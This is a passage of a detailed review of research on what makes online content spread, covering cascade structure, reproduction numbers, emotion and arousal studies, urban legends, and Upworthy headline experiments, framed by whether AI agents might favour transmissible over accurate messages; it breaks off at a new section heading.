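# What makes online content spread, and whether it would favour transmissible over accurate messages among AI agents

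## How the spread of online content is measured

Online content spreads when people pass it on. Most social platforms have a button for this (the retweet on Twitter, now X, or the share on Facebook), and every press leaves a record. Since about 2012 researchers have used these records, along with newspapers' most-emailed lists, headline tests and survey experiments, to find out which messages people pass on. Messages that stir strong emotion, use moral or negative language, or contain something new tend to spread more, and one well-known study of Twitter found that false news spread farther and faster than true news.

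Research on the spread of online content tries to measure transmissibility, which is how likely those who see a message are to pass it on. Accuracy, or whether the message's claims are true, is a separate property, and a message can have one without the other. This has become relevant to AI agents, which are language models that act over several steps with tools or an account and can exchange messages. If agents pass messages on roughly as people do, transmissible messages might crowd out accurate ones. However, most of the evidence so far comes from human platforms, and its numbers are easy to misread.

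### Cascades and their shape

A cascade is an original post together with the unbroken chain of reshares that descends from it. The same claim can start many cascades, since several people may post it independently. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) give an example in *The spread of true and false news online*. If ten people each post a rumour and nobody reshares it, the rumour has ten cascades of one user each. If two people post a second rumour and each post gets 100 reshares, that rumour has two cascades of 101 users each, counting the poster (the paper gives 100). The first rumour has five times as many cascades as the second but involves about a twentieth as many users.

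The number of users in a cascade is its size. Its depth is the number of reshare steps from the original post to the most distant reshare, and its breadth is the largest number of users at any one step. For speed, Vosoughi and colleagues timed how many minutes a cascade took to reach a given size or depth. Size alone leaves the route open. The 100 reshares of one of those posts could have come about in very different ways:

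| How the 100 reshares came about | Depth | Breadth | Structural virality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reshared the original post directly | 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Ten people reshared the original, and nine more reshared from each of the ten | 2 | 90 | 3.6 |
| Each person reshared from the one before, in a single line | 100 | 1 | 34 |

The last column is the average distance between all pairs of users in the cascade, counted in reshare steps. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, took the idea from mathematical chemistry. For a cascade of n users,

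structural virality = (1 / n(n − 1)) × the sum of d(i, j) over all ordered pairs of users i and j,

where d(i, j) is the length of the shortest path between the two. A pure broadcast scores about 2 at almost any size, because two people who both reshared the original each sit one step from the poster. Spread from person to person over many steps pushes the score up.

Depth is a simpler measure than structural virality, but one long branch can make a huge broadcast look deep. Average depth has a similar weakness. If a message passes through a long chain of accounts with few followers and then reaches a celebrity, most users end up far from the origin even though a single account produced nearly all the spread. Structural virality can also mislead, since two broadcasts joined by a long chain score high, but in the Twitter data it ranked cascades similarly to three alternative measures.

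### Who got it from whom

The size of a cascade is fairly easy to count, but measuring its depth, breadth and structural virality requires knowing who got the message from whom, and platforms rarely release that information. Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original poster, so every cascade would look like a pure broadcast if the data were taken literally.

So researchers infer the tree. When a user credited a source, Goel and colleagues used that credit. Otherwise, they picked the account that had posted the item most recently among those the user followed. They estimated that this method found the right source about 95% of the time overall, and 79% of the time when the user credited nobody. This kind of inference is still standard, and *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025), a study of corrections on X, also relies on it.

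The method assumes that people reshare from accounts they follow. This was reasonable for the Twitter timeline of 2011 but is much less so today, because half or more of X's "For You" feed comes from accounts the user does not follow, as DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) point out in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*. They rebuilt 28,062 Twitter cascades under a range of assumptions, giving more weight either to resharers with many followers or to recent ones. For cascades of about 100 users or more, the links in two reconstructions of the same cascade overlapped by less than 0.2 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Of 135 comparisons between methods on depth, breadth and structural virality, 122 showed a significant difference. Nobody has the data to determine which reconstruction is correct. The number of users is the same in all of them,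 so findings about a cascade's size are more reliable than findings about its depth.

Facebook's internal records can show more accurately how a post spread. For *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta, the platform's owner, and linked each reshare to the post whose reshare button the user clicked. That link may not capture everyone who influenced the user, who may have seen the same post from three friends before resharing it from one of them.

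### Popularity comes mostly from broadcasts

The phrase "going viral" implies that content spreads from person to person, like a disease. Goel and colleagues checked whether popular content spreads that way, using about a billion diffusion events on Twitter between July 2011 and June 2012. Each event consisted of one user's original post of a link to a news story, video, image or petition, and all the reposts that followed from it.

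Nearly all of these spread very little. The mean cascade had 1.3 users, so ten introductions led to about three further posts. Only 0.025% of cascades, roughly one in 4,000, reached 100 users, which is why the study needed a billion events to find 219,855 cascades large enough to examine.

Those large cascades ranged from near-perfect broadcasts to deep branching trees, but their structural virality was typically low. For images and videos, the median stayed under 3 for cascades of 10,000 reposts or more, close to the minimum of about 2. Petitions spread more from person to person, with medians between 7 and 8. The median for news was about 3 for cascades of 100 and somewhat under 8 for the largest ones. The correlation between size and structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions and essentially zero for images and videos, which suggests that larger cascades did not generally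 grow through longer chains of sharing. Goel and colleagues concluded that popularity depends largely on the size of the biggest single broadcast within the cascade.

Facebook in 2020 looked broadly similar. Among the roughly one billion posts with at least one reshare that González-Bailón and colleagues examined, 1.2% reached 100 reshares, and high structural virality was rare. This percentage excludes posts that nobody reshared, so it isn't comparable with Twitter's 0.025%. Pages, the accounts that celebrities and news outlets use, started more than half of the large cascades. Facebook caps an ordinary user's friends at 5,000 but doesn't limit a Page's followers. A message's reach therefore depends on who posted it and what the platform allowed as well as on its content, so popularity alone doesn't show how transmissible a message is.

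### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further shares that one share of a message produces. Epidemiologists describe diseases in the same way, by the number of new cases that one case produces. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (Cheng, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the simplest branching model as its baseline. In this model, each participant puts the message before k other people, and each of them passes it on with probability p, so R = k × p.

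Start with one post. On average it produces R shares at the first step, R² at the second and Rⁿ at step n. If R is below 1 these numbers shrink, and the mean size of the whole cascade is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R).

If R is above 1 the expected numbers grow at each step, until the message runs out of people who have not seen it.

Suppose two messages each reach 100 new people per share, and 0.5% of those people share the first message while 0.85% share the second. Each share then leads to an average of R = 0.5 further shares for the first message and R = 0.85 for the second, which is 1.7 times as many. The mean cascade size is 1 / (1 − R), or 2 shares for the first message and about 6.7 for the second, a little over three times as many. The gap widens with each step. At step ten, the expected number of shares is 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 for the first message and 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197 for the second,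 about 200 times as many. Someone who looked only at cascades ten steps deep would think people found the second message far more appealing, although only 3.5 more people in every thousand chose to share it.

This crude model ignores overlapping audiences and gives every user the same reach. When Goel and colleagues simulated something close to it, cascade sizes clustered tightly around the mean, unlike in the real data. They got much better results with a network in which a few accounts had up to a million followers. With R at about 0.5, that version reproduced how often cascades reach 100 users and the weak correlation between size and shape, but not the full variety of shapes. If this version is right, even the biggest cascades can happen when each share leads to fewer than one further share on average, because a message occasionally reaches an account with a huge following. The content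 still matters. In *Infectivity enhances prediction of viral cascades in Twitter*, Li, Cranmer and colleagues (2019) estimated a separate infectivity for each piece of content from its earliest retweets, which improved predictions of how far it would spread.

Published values of R depend on which users are averaged. Cheng and colleagues studied 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook and report a reproduction number of about 1.8. This doesn't contradict an R of 0.5, because they averaged only over participants who had at least one follow-on share, so the result had to be at least 1. In any finished cascade, the average over all n users is (n − 1)/n, just under 1, because everybody except the original poster came from exactly one other user. Their more useful finding is that k and p trade off, so that few exposures with a high chance of joining did as well as many with a low chance. Ordinary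 reshare cascades needed about 79 exposures per participant, while challenges in which people nominated their friends by name, like the Ice Bucket Challenge, needed about 6.

### Exposure, clicks, shares and belief

A person can see a message without clicking on it, click on it without sharing it, and share it without believing it. The term "engagement" usually covers clicks, likes, replies and shares, which makes it easier to confuse these actions. For example, *Misinformation on Facebook got six times more clicks than factual news* (2021), an item on the news aggregator AllSides, refers to clicks in its headline but to likes, shares and interactions in its text. A headline can easily draw clicks from people who would never share it under their own names.

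Exposure is the hardest of these for outside researchers to observe. González-Bailón and colleagues had Facebook's view counts, and they stress that most users look at posts but rarely reshare them. Cascades with at least 100 reshares drew 54.5% of views in their data, so a study limited to those cascades would miss nearly half of all views. Share counts also understate the reach of posts that many people see but few reshare.

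These records do not show whether people believed what they shared. *A Re-Conceptualization of Online Misinformation Diffusion* (2022) argues that people spread news mostly for the social reasons that drive gossip, and that sharing a claim does not establish belief in it. Wider circulation does not necessarily change minds either. A 2023 paper in *Science*, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, states in its title that reshares amplify political news "but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

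### Correlation, cause and two kinds of ratio

Most cascade research is observational. Researchers collect what people shared and look for features associated with more sharing. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false rumours were more novel than true ones and that users were more likely to retweet novel information, but they state that they cannot claim novelty causes retweets. Novel posts might also be angrier, cluster around elections, or come from different kinds of accounts. Statistical controls can adjust only for the differences that researchers measured.

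In a randomized study, the researcher randomly assigns people to see different versions of a message. The groups are then alike on average in everything else, so a difference in sharing larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the version. These studies are usually less realistic, however. Many record a click, or an answer to "would you share this?", instead of an actual share, and the result may not carry over to a live feed.

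Both kinds of study often report results as ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Vosoughi and colleagues write that falsehoods were "70% more likely" to be retweeted. This figure comes from a logistic regression, which works in odds, so it is probably an odds ratio of 1.7. When sharing is rare, an odds ratio of 1.7 does mean nearly 70% more likely, since it raises a 1% chance to about 1.69%. But it raises a 50% chance to only 63%, which is 26% more likely.

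For counts, such as the number of retweets, the usual measure is the incidence rate ratio (IRR), the factor by which the expected count is multiplied when a predictor rises by one unit. If the IRR for each additional angry word is 1.2, a post expected to get 10 retweets without such words would be expected to get 12 with one, 14.4 with two and about 25 with five. The size of an IRR depends on the predictor's unit. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* reports that, compared with true rumours, one standard deviation more positive sentiment goes with 61.44% larger cascades for false rumours, a multiplier of about 1.61. A standard deviation measures how much posts typically vary and may correspond to many words or few, so that multiplier cannot be compared directly with a per-word IRR of 1.2. An expected count is also an average, and where one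 cascade in 4,000 reaches 100 users, a few very large cascades can raise the average while the typical post still gets no retweets.

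## Emotional arousal and the New York Times most-emailed list

In 2008 the New York Times website kept a running list of the articles readers had emailed most in the past 24 hours. Berger and Milkman (2012), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, used the list to test whether the emotions an article evokes predict whether people share it. Their program visited the home page every 15 minutes from 30 August to 30 November 2008 and recorded 6,956 articles, of which 20% made the list.

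If the most-emailed articles are mostly cheerful, readers might prefer to share cheerful articles, or the newspaper might publish a lot of them. Berger and Milkman could tell these explanations apart because they also recorded the 80% of articles that didn't make the list.

### Coding the articles

A word-counting program scored each article using a list of 7,630 words that human readers had classed as positive or negative. An article's positivity was its percentage of positive words minus its percentage of negative words. Its emotionality was the percentage of its words that were either positive or negative, which averaged 7.43% across articles.

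Measuring specific emotions required human judgement, so raters scored a random 2,566 of the articles from 1 to 5 on how much each evoked awe, anger, anxiety or sadness, with a separate group of three raters for each emotion. "What Red Ink? Wall Street Paid Hefty Bonuses" scored high on anger, and "Rare Treatment Is Reported to Cure AIDS Patient" scored high on awe. Berger and Milkman gave the remaining 63% of articles the average score and added a variable to flag them. They got similar results when they left those articles out.

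Most articles evoked little emotion. The average anger score was 1.47 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.51, so "one standard deviation more anger" means about half a point.

An article displayed prominently on the home page will be emailed more whatever emotion it evokes, so the analysis controlled for how long each article spent in each of seven regions of the home page and for its place in the printed paper. It also controlled for the article's length and reading difficulty, the day and time of its release, and its author's gender and fame (measured by Google hits). Raters scored each article's usefulness, interest and surprise as well, so that their effects would not be attributed to emotion.

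### What predicted a place on the list

The table shows how an article's chance of making the most-emailed list differed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each characteristic, holding the others fixed. The odds ratios are calculated from the paper's regression coefficients, and the last column comes from its chart of the results.

| One standard deviation more | Odds ratio | Change in probability of making the list |
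|---|---|---|
| Anger | 1.46 | +34% |
| Awe | 1.40 | +30% |
| Practical usefulness | 1.40 | +30% |
| Interest | 1.34 | +25% |
| Anxiety | 1.27 | +21% |
| Emotionality | 1.25 | +18% |
| Surprise | 1.17 | +14% |
| Positivity | 1.17 | +13% |
| Sadness | 0.84 | −16% |

In their text, Berger and Milkman write that more anger raises the odds of making the list by 34%. Their chart labels the same figure as a change in probability, and the arithmetic agrees with the chart. An odds ratio of 1.46 takes a 20% chance to about 26.8%, which is 34% higher. (Sadness is the odd one out, since the same calculation gives a fall of about 13%.)

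Berger and Milkman compare the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in anger to that of an extra 2.9 hours as the website's lead story, nearly four times the average article's time there. They conclude that content matters about as much as placement. That seems fair for an increase of that size, but the emotion measures explain little of the overall variation. On McFadden's R², where 0 means the predictors add nothing, positivity alone scored 0.00 and all six emotion measures together scored 0.07. Adding the controls, including usefulness and interest, raised the score to 0.28.

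### The arousal theory

More positive articles were more likely to make the most-emailed list, but so were articles that evoked anger or anxiety. Articles that evoked sadness were less likely to make it. Valence, meaning whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant, can't explain the difference between anger and sadness by itself, because both are unpleasant.

Berger and Milkman's explanation is that anger, anxiety and awe increase physiological arousal, while sadness decreases it. Earlier experiments had found that aroused people are quicker to act, for example by getting up to help someone, and sharing an article is also an action. So arousing emotions should increase sharing whether or not they are pleasant, and sadness should reduce it. Pleasantness can still matter, since people may prefer to be known for sharing upbeat stories.

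The newspaper data support the arousal theory only loosely. They include no measure of arousal, and sadness is the only low-arousal emotion in them. When Berger and Milkman controlled for the article's topic, the sadness coefficient shrank from −0.17 to −0.12 and was no longer significant at the 5% level, while the coefficients for anger, awe and anxiety remained significant.

They then ran three laboratory experiments, randomly assigning each participant to one of two versions of a story. Participants rated how likely they would be to share it and how active, fired up and energetic they felt, all on seven-point scales. The last two columns give the mean for the more emotional version first.

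| Emotion varied | Participants | More emotional version | Less emotional version | Willingness to share | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 49 | A pork sausage brand hires a rabbi as its spokesperson | The brand hires a farmer | 3.97 vs 2.92 | 3.73 vs 2.92 |
| Anger | 45 | An airline damages a band's guitars and won't pay | The airline damages the guitars but will help pay | 5.71 vs 3.37 | 4.48 vs 3.00 |
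| Sadness | 47 | A woman recovers from injuries suffered on September 11 | A woman recovers from a fall on the office stairs | 2.39 vs 3.80 | 2.75 vs 3.89 |

The sadness experiment is the most informative of these because the September 11 version did clearly worse. It should have done better if strong emotion of any kind made a story more compelling.

In each experiment, Berger and Milkman also tested whether arousal explained the difference in sharing. They found that it did, though the result for anger was borderline (p = .05). This evidence is weaker than the rest because they randomized the story but not the arousal. Participants rated their arousal in the same session as their willingness to share, so something else about the story could have affected both. For example, a story about an airline that refuses to pay for broken guitars gives readers a practical reason to warn their friends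 as well as a reason to be angry. Each version had only about 23 participants, and each emotion was tested with only one pair of stories. None of the experiments tested a pleasant low-arousal emotion such as contentment, which would have been a natural check on the theory.

Milkman and Berger later came closer to holding the facts of a story fixed. They asked more than 800 scientists to summarize a recent finding and showed each of over 7,000 laypeople one of the summaries. Some of the scientists were co-authors describing the same finding. People were more willing to share the versions that were more emotional, more positive and more useful. *The Secret to Online Success*, which describes the study, also states that awe-inspiring content is more likely to take off than content that makes people angry, but anger came out slightly ahead of awe in the New York Times results.

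### From the list to online spread

The most-emailed list shows which articles were emailed often enough to beat the others at the time, but not how many times each was emailed. Berger and Milkman allowed for differences between days and ran further analyses using an article's rank and its time on the list, but both of those also measure popularity relative to other articles.

More importantly, the list covers only one step of spread. It counts readers who emailed an article from the website but doesn't record whether the recipients passed it on, so it can't be used to estimate a reproduction number or the shape of a cascade.

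Emailing an article also differs from resharing it in public. When Berger and Milkman asked 343 readers whom they had last shared an article with, 42% named friends and 40% relatives. People may choose differently when everyone they know can see what they share. A second list, of the articles that appeared in the most blogs, provides some evidence of this. Anger, positivity and emotionality again improved an article's chances of making the list and sadness reduced them, but useful articles, which did well by email, were marginally less likely to make it. In *Social Sharing Design* (2016), Heimbach found that controversial topics were less likely to be shared on Facebook, even though people discussed them actively on message boards that didn't disclose their identity.

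The field data are observational, too. An article about bankers' bonuses during a financial crisis evokes anger, but it's also important news that many people want to discuss, and controlling for topic doesn't fully separate the effect of anger from the effect of importance.

Berger and Milkman did not vary or measure accuracy, which is the main limitation for judging whether transmissible messages beat accurate ones. All the articles came from one edited newspaper and nearly all were presumably accurate, so the study compares accurate articles that differ in how emotional they are. Awe helps a report of a real medical advance spread, and it might help a hoax in the same way. Arousal would favour falsehood only if false messages tended to be more arousing, which the study did not test.

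### Replications and other platforms

Heimbach and Hinz (2016), in *The impact of content sentiment and emotionality on content virality*, repeated the analysis on the most-emailed list of Germany's leading news magazine and on three other channels, which included likes and tweets. They did not reproduce every effect, but describe their results as consistent with the original across all four channels. They also found that sharing rose with positivity up to a point and then fell, so moderately positive articles spread best. A straight-line estimate like the 13% in the table would not show this decline.

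Studies of political tweets give more evidence on public resharing. In two datasets totalling more than 165,000 tweets, Stieglitz and Dang-Xuan's *Emotions and Information Diffusion in Social Media* found that people tended to retweet emotionally charged messages more often and more quickly than neutral ones. Pivecka and colleagues (2022) had human coders code more than 3,000 tweets by five Austrian party leaders for the emotion each was meant to evoke. Tweets meant to evoke negative emotions were less likely to be retweeted than those meant to evoke positive ones, which fits Berger and Milkman's result for positivity. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, and headline experiments at the website Upworthy found a different mix of emotional effects.

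*Are Emotion-Expressing Messages More Shared on Social Media?* (Chen, Yan and Leach, 2022) provides the best available estimate of the average effect. It pooled 19 studies of health and crisis messages, covering about 4.6 million observations, and found a correlation of r = 0.09 between expressing emotion and being shared (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.11). Squaring the correlation shows that expressing emotion accounts for under 1% of the variation in sharing.

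Even this may be too high. The pooled studies showed signs of publication bias, which arises when studies that find an effect are more likely to reach print. The results also varied a great deal with how researchers had worked:

| Studies compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Twitter / other platforms | 0.065 / 0.124 |
| Negative / positive / both kinds of emotion | 0.044 / 0.123 / 0.117 |
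| Coding by computer / by people | 0.070 / 0.186 |
| All retrieved messages / random sample / non-random sample | 0.035 / 0.084 / 0.210 |

The last row is the most worrying, since some of the non-random samples were made up of messages chosen for their popularity, which can exaggerate the correlation. In studies that analysed every message they retrieved, the correlation was only 0.035. These comparisons overlap, though, so sampling may not fully explain the difference.

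Chen and colleagues argue that a small effect could still matter because shares accumulate. Small differences in the reproduction number do compound. But many of the pooled studies counted all the shares a message had received, so their correlations already include any compounding that took place.

The meta-analysis doesn't test the arousal theory. It groups emotions by whether they are positive or negative, so anger and sadness count as the same thing, though under the theory they should have opposite effects. Where a study reported separate results for several specific emotions, Chen and colleagues picked one at random. The meta-analysis also covers the emotion a message expresses, which may differ from what readers feel.

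### Disgusting legends and plausible ones

In an earlier set of studies, *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) came closer to the question of accuracy by asking whether urban legends succeed because people find them believable or because they provoke emotion. They focused on disgust because it's less obvious that people would want to pass on something disgusting than something funny or frightening.

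In the first study, 63 students rated 112 legends, with at least eight ratings per legend. Students rated themselves more likely to pass on legends that evoked more disgust, after the analysis controlled for plausibility and story quality (standardized coefficient 0.27). Plausibility also helped, with a slightly larger coefficient of 0.34. Since both mattered in his own data, Heath overstated the case when he said, in Stanford Magazine's *Legendary Subjects*, that legends are selected "not because they're true, but because they punch emotional buttons".

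In the second study, an experiment, Heath and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 12 legends, with low, medium and high levels of disgust. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soda. He notices the smell and drinks nothing in the mildest version, drinks some of the soda in the middle one, and swallows pieces of the rat in the most disgusting one. Each of 42 students read all 12 legends at a single level of disgust. Willingness to pass the stories on was 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale for the most disgusting versions than for the mildest, while the middle versions scored no higher than the mildest. The most disgusting version scored higher than the mildest in 10 of the 12 legends.

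The students also rated the most disgusting versions as the least plausible. More plausible stories were still more likely to be passed on, other things equal, but the extra disgust increased sharing by more than the lower plausibility reduced it. This is a small example of a more transmissible version beating a more believable one, and it depended on someone being free to change the story. A newspaper reporter who wants a more emotional article is supposed to find one in the facts.

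Stated willingness may not match behaviour, so in the third study Heath and colleagues counted how many of ten urban-legend websites listed each of 76 legends. They coded each legend for seven disgusting motifs, such as contact with rats or eating something contaminated, and each additional motif raised the chance of a listing on another site by about 20%. Plausibility did not significantly predict how many sites listed a legend. But the people who ran these sites collected and debunked legends, so they may have particularly liked disgusting ones.

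Berger and Milkman also tested disgust and found no significant relationship between it and making the most-emailed list, perhaps because New York Times articles rarely evoke it. Heath and colleagues measured how plausible students found the legends, but did not compare stories known to be true with those known to be false.

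## Negative words in Upworthy's headline experiments

Upworthy, a publisher founded in 2012, compared several headlines for the same article tens of thousands of times. These comparisons isolate the effect of wording better than comparisons between different articles. Upworthy found existing online material, wrote new headlines for it and promoted it on social media. In one early success, it renamed the video "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" as "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views.

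### How the tests worked

For each story, Upworthy's staff made several "packages", each with a headline, an image and sometimes a short excerpt. When a visitor opened a page on the site, the software picked one package at random, displayed it beside or below the main article, and recorded whether the visitor clicked. Upworthy ran only one test at a time. Editors watched the click counts, stopped the test when they thought they had seen enough, and chose a package for the whole site.

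Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published the records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. The records cover 150,817 packages, about 538 million views and 8.2 million clicks. A "view" means only that the page included the package, which was sometimes at the bottom, where a visitor might never scroll. The tests therefore probably understate how much a headline affects people who read it.

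Every package in a test led to the same article and appeared in the same position to a similar mix of visitors, so the article's topic, author and placement can't explain why one package beat another. Images could still differ, so researchers either compare packages that share an image or check that their results hold when they exclude tests with different images.

Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Author Correction* that 7,004 tests in the archive, or 22% of the total, were probably not properly randomized. These tests ran between June 2013 and January 2014. Outside researchers had noticed that some packages received suspiciously more views than others in the same test. The correction's best guess is that a web cache served one version of the page to everybody for a while before moving on to the next, so people who visited at different times saw different headlines. Teams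 that had published causal findings from the archive reran their analyses without these tests, and none of the findings changed materially (Matias, 2024).

### The effect of a negative word

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, started with 22,743 tests, with about 105,000 headlines, more than 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. They removed the many tests that varied only the image, which left 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines, 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks. They had already fixed their hypotheses and methods using a separate part of the archive, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

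The researchers counted words from a standard dictionary of 744 negative words, such as "wrong" and "bad", and 620 positive ones, such as "love" and "pretty". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three more clicks per 10,000 views.

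That is small compared with the differences between headlines for the same story. In one test, for a story about a little girl and five cartoons, a headline ending "It Still Crushed Me" was clicked in 1.10% of views, while one describing the girl's words as "Incredibly Troubling" was clicked in 0.66%. The first rate is two-thirds higher, although each headline contains one negative word by the dictionary's count.

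Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, tried to predict which headline got the higher click rate in each of 24,333 pairs from the same archive. Using eleven features of the wording, they were right 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their estimates imply that a headline with negative words would beat one without them about 54% or 55% of the time, other features being equal. First-person words such as "I" and "my" helped slightly more.

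They found no significant effect of positive words. They recorded only which headline won and whether each kind of word was present, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the evidence that positive words reduce clicks is weaker than the evidence that negative words increase them.

Robertson and colleagues describe their result as causal. I would qualify that in one respect, because Upworthy randomized which headline each reader saw, but editors chose the words.

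A negative headline may also have been more vivid or intriguing than the headlines it was tested against. The analysis controlled for length and reading difficulty, but couldn't control for everything an editor might change along with the negative word.

### Anger, fear, joy and sadness

Berger and Milkman's arousal theory implies that anger and fear make a message more likely to spread and sadness makes it less likely to. Robertson and colleagues scored headlines for anger, fear, sadness and joy using a dictionary that links words to emotions.

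| One standard deviation more | Change in the odds of a click | Direction the arousal theory would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | +0.7% | Down |
| Fear | −0.7% | Up |
| Anger | No clear effect | Up |
| Joy | −0.9% | Up, if the joy is arousing |

The effects of sadness and fear were both the opposite of what the theory predicts. The anger result was inconclusive, since the data could not rule out a small effect in either direction. The best support for the theory comes from an exploratory analysis in which outrage was associated with more clicks, but outrage was one of 24 combinations of emotions that the team tested.

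The experiments measured clicks, so they don't refute the arousal theory, which is about sharing. Robertson and colleagues suggest that people click in private on whatever interests them but consider their reputation and their group when they share, so anger and fear may matter more for sharing. This is compatible with their finding that moral words, which earlier research had linked to wider spread on social media, reduced clicks on Upworthy.

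The emotion scores are also a poor measure of arousal. They correlated with human ratings of the same headlines at only 0.22 to 0.30. Each score was an emotion's share of the headline's emotional words, which measures the mix of emotions but not their strength. A headline whose emotional words were all sad would score 100% for sadness whether it had one such word or five.

### When curiosity gaps backfire

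Upworthy was known for "curiosity gap" headlines, which hold back information so that people have to click to get it. Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results on whether these work. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) suspected that the answer depends on how much a headline already reveals. They scored headlines by the average concreteness of their words, on a scale where "tomato" gets 5 and "idea" gets 1.62, and compared headlines within each of 8,977 tests.

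When the headlines in a test were very vague on average, the more concrete ones got more clicks, but when they were already fairly concrete, the vaguer ones did better. At the vague extreme, the model predicts a click rate of 0.91% for a more concrete headline and 0.86% for a less concrete one. At the concrete extreme, it predicts 1.06% for the more concrete headline and 1.17% for the less concrete one. This fits laboratory findings that people are most curious when they know part of an answer.

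Curiosity gaps can backfire, but only 8.7% of the tests were in the range where more concreteness significantly increased clicks, while 50.9% were in the range where it significantly reduced them. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias acknowledge that Upworthy's audience may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines. Still, in about half of the tests, a headline could gain clicks by telling readers less, without becoming false.

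### Other news sites

The 2.3% may not apply elsewhere. The preprint *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* combines a much larger set of headline experiments, more than 150,000 from 398 news platforms, and reports no average effect of negative wording, with large differences between platforms. Follow-up experiments with 8,369 participants suggest that the effect depends on readers' goals. Readers who wanted credible information tended to see negative language as manipulative and engaged less, while it could make a headline more appealing to readers who wanted enjoyment. Upworthy may have attracted more readers who wanted enjoyment.

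### From clicks to shares

The Upworthy archive doesn't record shares. If people have to click on a story before sharing it, and those who click on the negative version are as likely to share it as those who click on the other version, then 2.3% more clicks means a 2.3% higher reproduction number (R). In the simple branching model, this increases the mean cascade from 2 shares to 2.05 if R starts at 0.5, and from 6.7 to 7.7 if R starts at 0.85. But the second assumption could easily be wrong, because people who click on a negative headline might find the story less worth sharing.

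In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024) measured sharing directly. They counted about 579 million Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to 95,282 articles published by the Daily Mail, Guardian, New York Post and New York Times from 2019 to 2021. Roughly 99% of the posts were on Facebook. A dictionary-based program classed each article as negative or positive by the average score of its emotional words.

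Negative articles got an estimated 91% more posts than positive ones. The difference was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter, and negative articles got more posts for all four outlets on both platforms. According to the abstract, users were "1.91 times more likely" to share negative articles, but the model estimates the number of posts per article. It uses a logarithmic scale, which limits the influence of a few hugely popular articles.

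Counting retweets along with the original tweets raised the Twitter figure from 34% to 61%. Yet an individual tweet linking to a negative article got only about 2% more retweets. These figures are hard to reconcile. The logarithmic scale may explain the difference, since it gives less weight to the few tweets with very many retweets.

The 91% isn't comparable with Upworthy's 2.3%, which is the effect of one negative word in a headline for the same story. Watson and colleagues compared different stories. They could only adjust for characteristics such as date, length, sentence length and, in some versions, topic, and did not adjust for an article's place on the home page. For example, a report of a rising death toll during the pandemic would count as negative, but people also had good reasons to share it.

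The target of the negativity seems to matter for both clicks and shares. Watson and colleagues found that negativity generally made more difference to shares of articles about politicians on the opposite side from the newspaper. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, a 2025 preprint by Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in Upworthy's tests. Negativity about groups other than the reader's own raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group.

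### Why positive articles were emailed more

Berger and Milkman found that positive articles were more likely to make the New York Times most-emailed list, which seems to contradict both of these results. The three studies differ in several ways:

| | Most-emailed list, 2008 | Upworthy, 2013–2015 | Four news sites, 2019–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Emailing an article | Clicking on a headline | Posting a link |
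| Usual audience | Friends and relatives | Nobody | Followers or online friends |
| Comparison | Different articles | Headlines for one article | Different articles |
| Text scored | Article | Headline | Article |
| Home-page placement | Statistical control | Same for every version | No control |
| Did better | Positive | Negative | Negative |

The choice of newspaper can't be the whole explanation, since the New York Times is also one of Watson and colleagues' four outlets. The difference between private and public acts can't be either, since negativity increased both clicking, the most private of the three acts, and posting, the most public. People may prefer to send cheerful stories to particular friends and post alarming ones to a crowd, but none of these studies tested this by following the same articles through all three acts.

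Where editors place articles may explain some of the conflict. If they give grave news the best positions, more people will see it and post it. That would inflate Watson and colleagues' estimate but have less effect on Berger and Milkman's. The findings also conflict less than they seem to, because articles that evoked anger or anxiety did well on the most-emailed list too.

Other studies of sharing, cited by Watson and colleagues, have also had mixed results. Trilling, Tolochko and Burscher found that positivity predicted shares of Dutch news articles better than negativity did, while de León and Trilling found that negativity increased the sharing of political news from Mexican sites. Neither kind of content seems likely to have a general advantage across audiences and platforms.

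### Same story, different headline

Every headline in an Upworthy test led to the same story, so the tests can't show whether a false story would attract more clicks than a true one. One headline might exaggerate the article while another described it fairly, but the archive has no accuracy ratings. Researchers would need to check each headline against its article to learn whether the exaggerated versions won. Watson and colleagues did not rate their articles for accuracy either, so their result concerns only the tone of news from four established outlets.

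## Moral-emotional words and retweets

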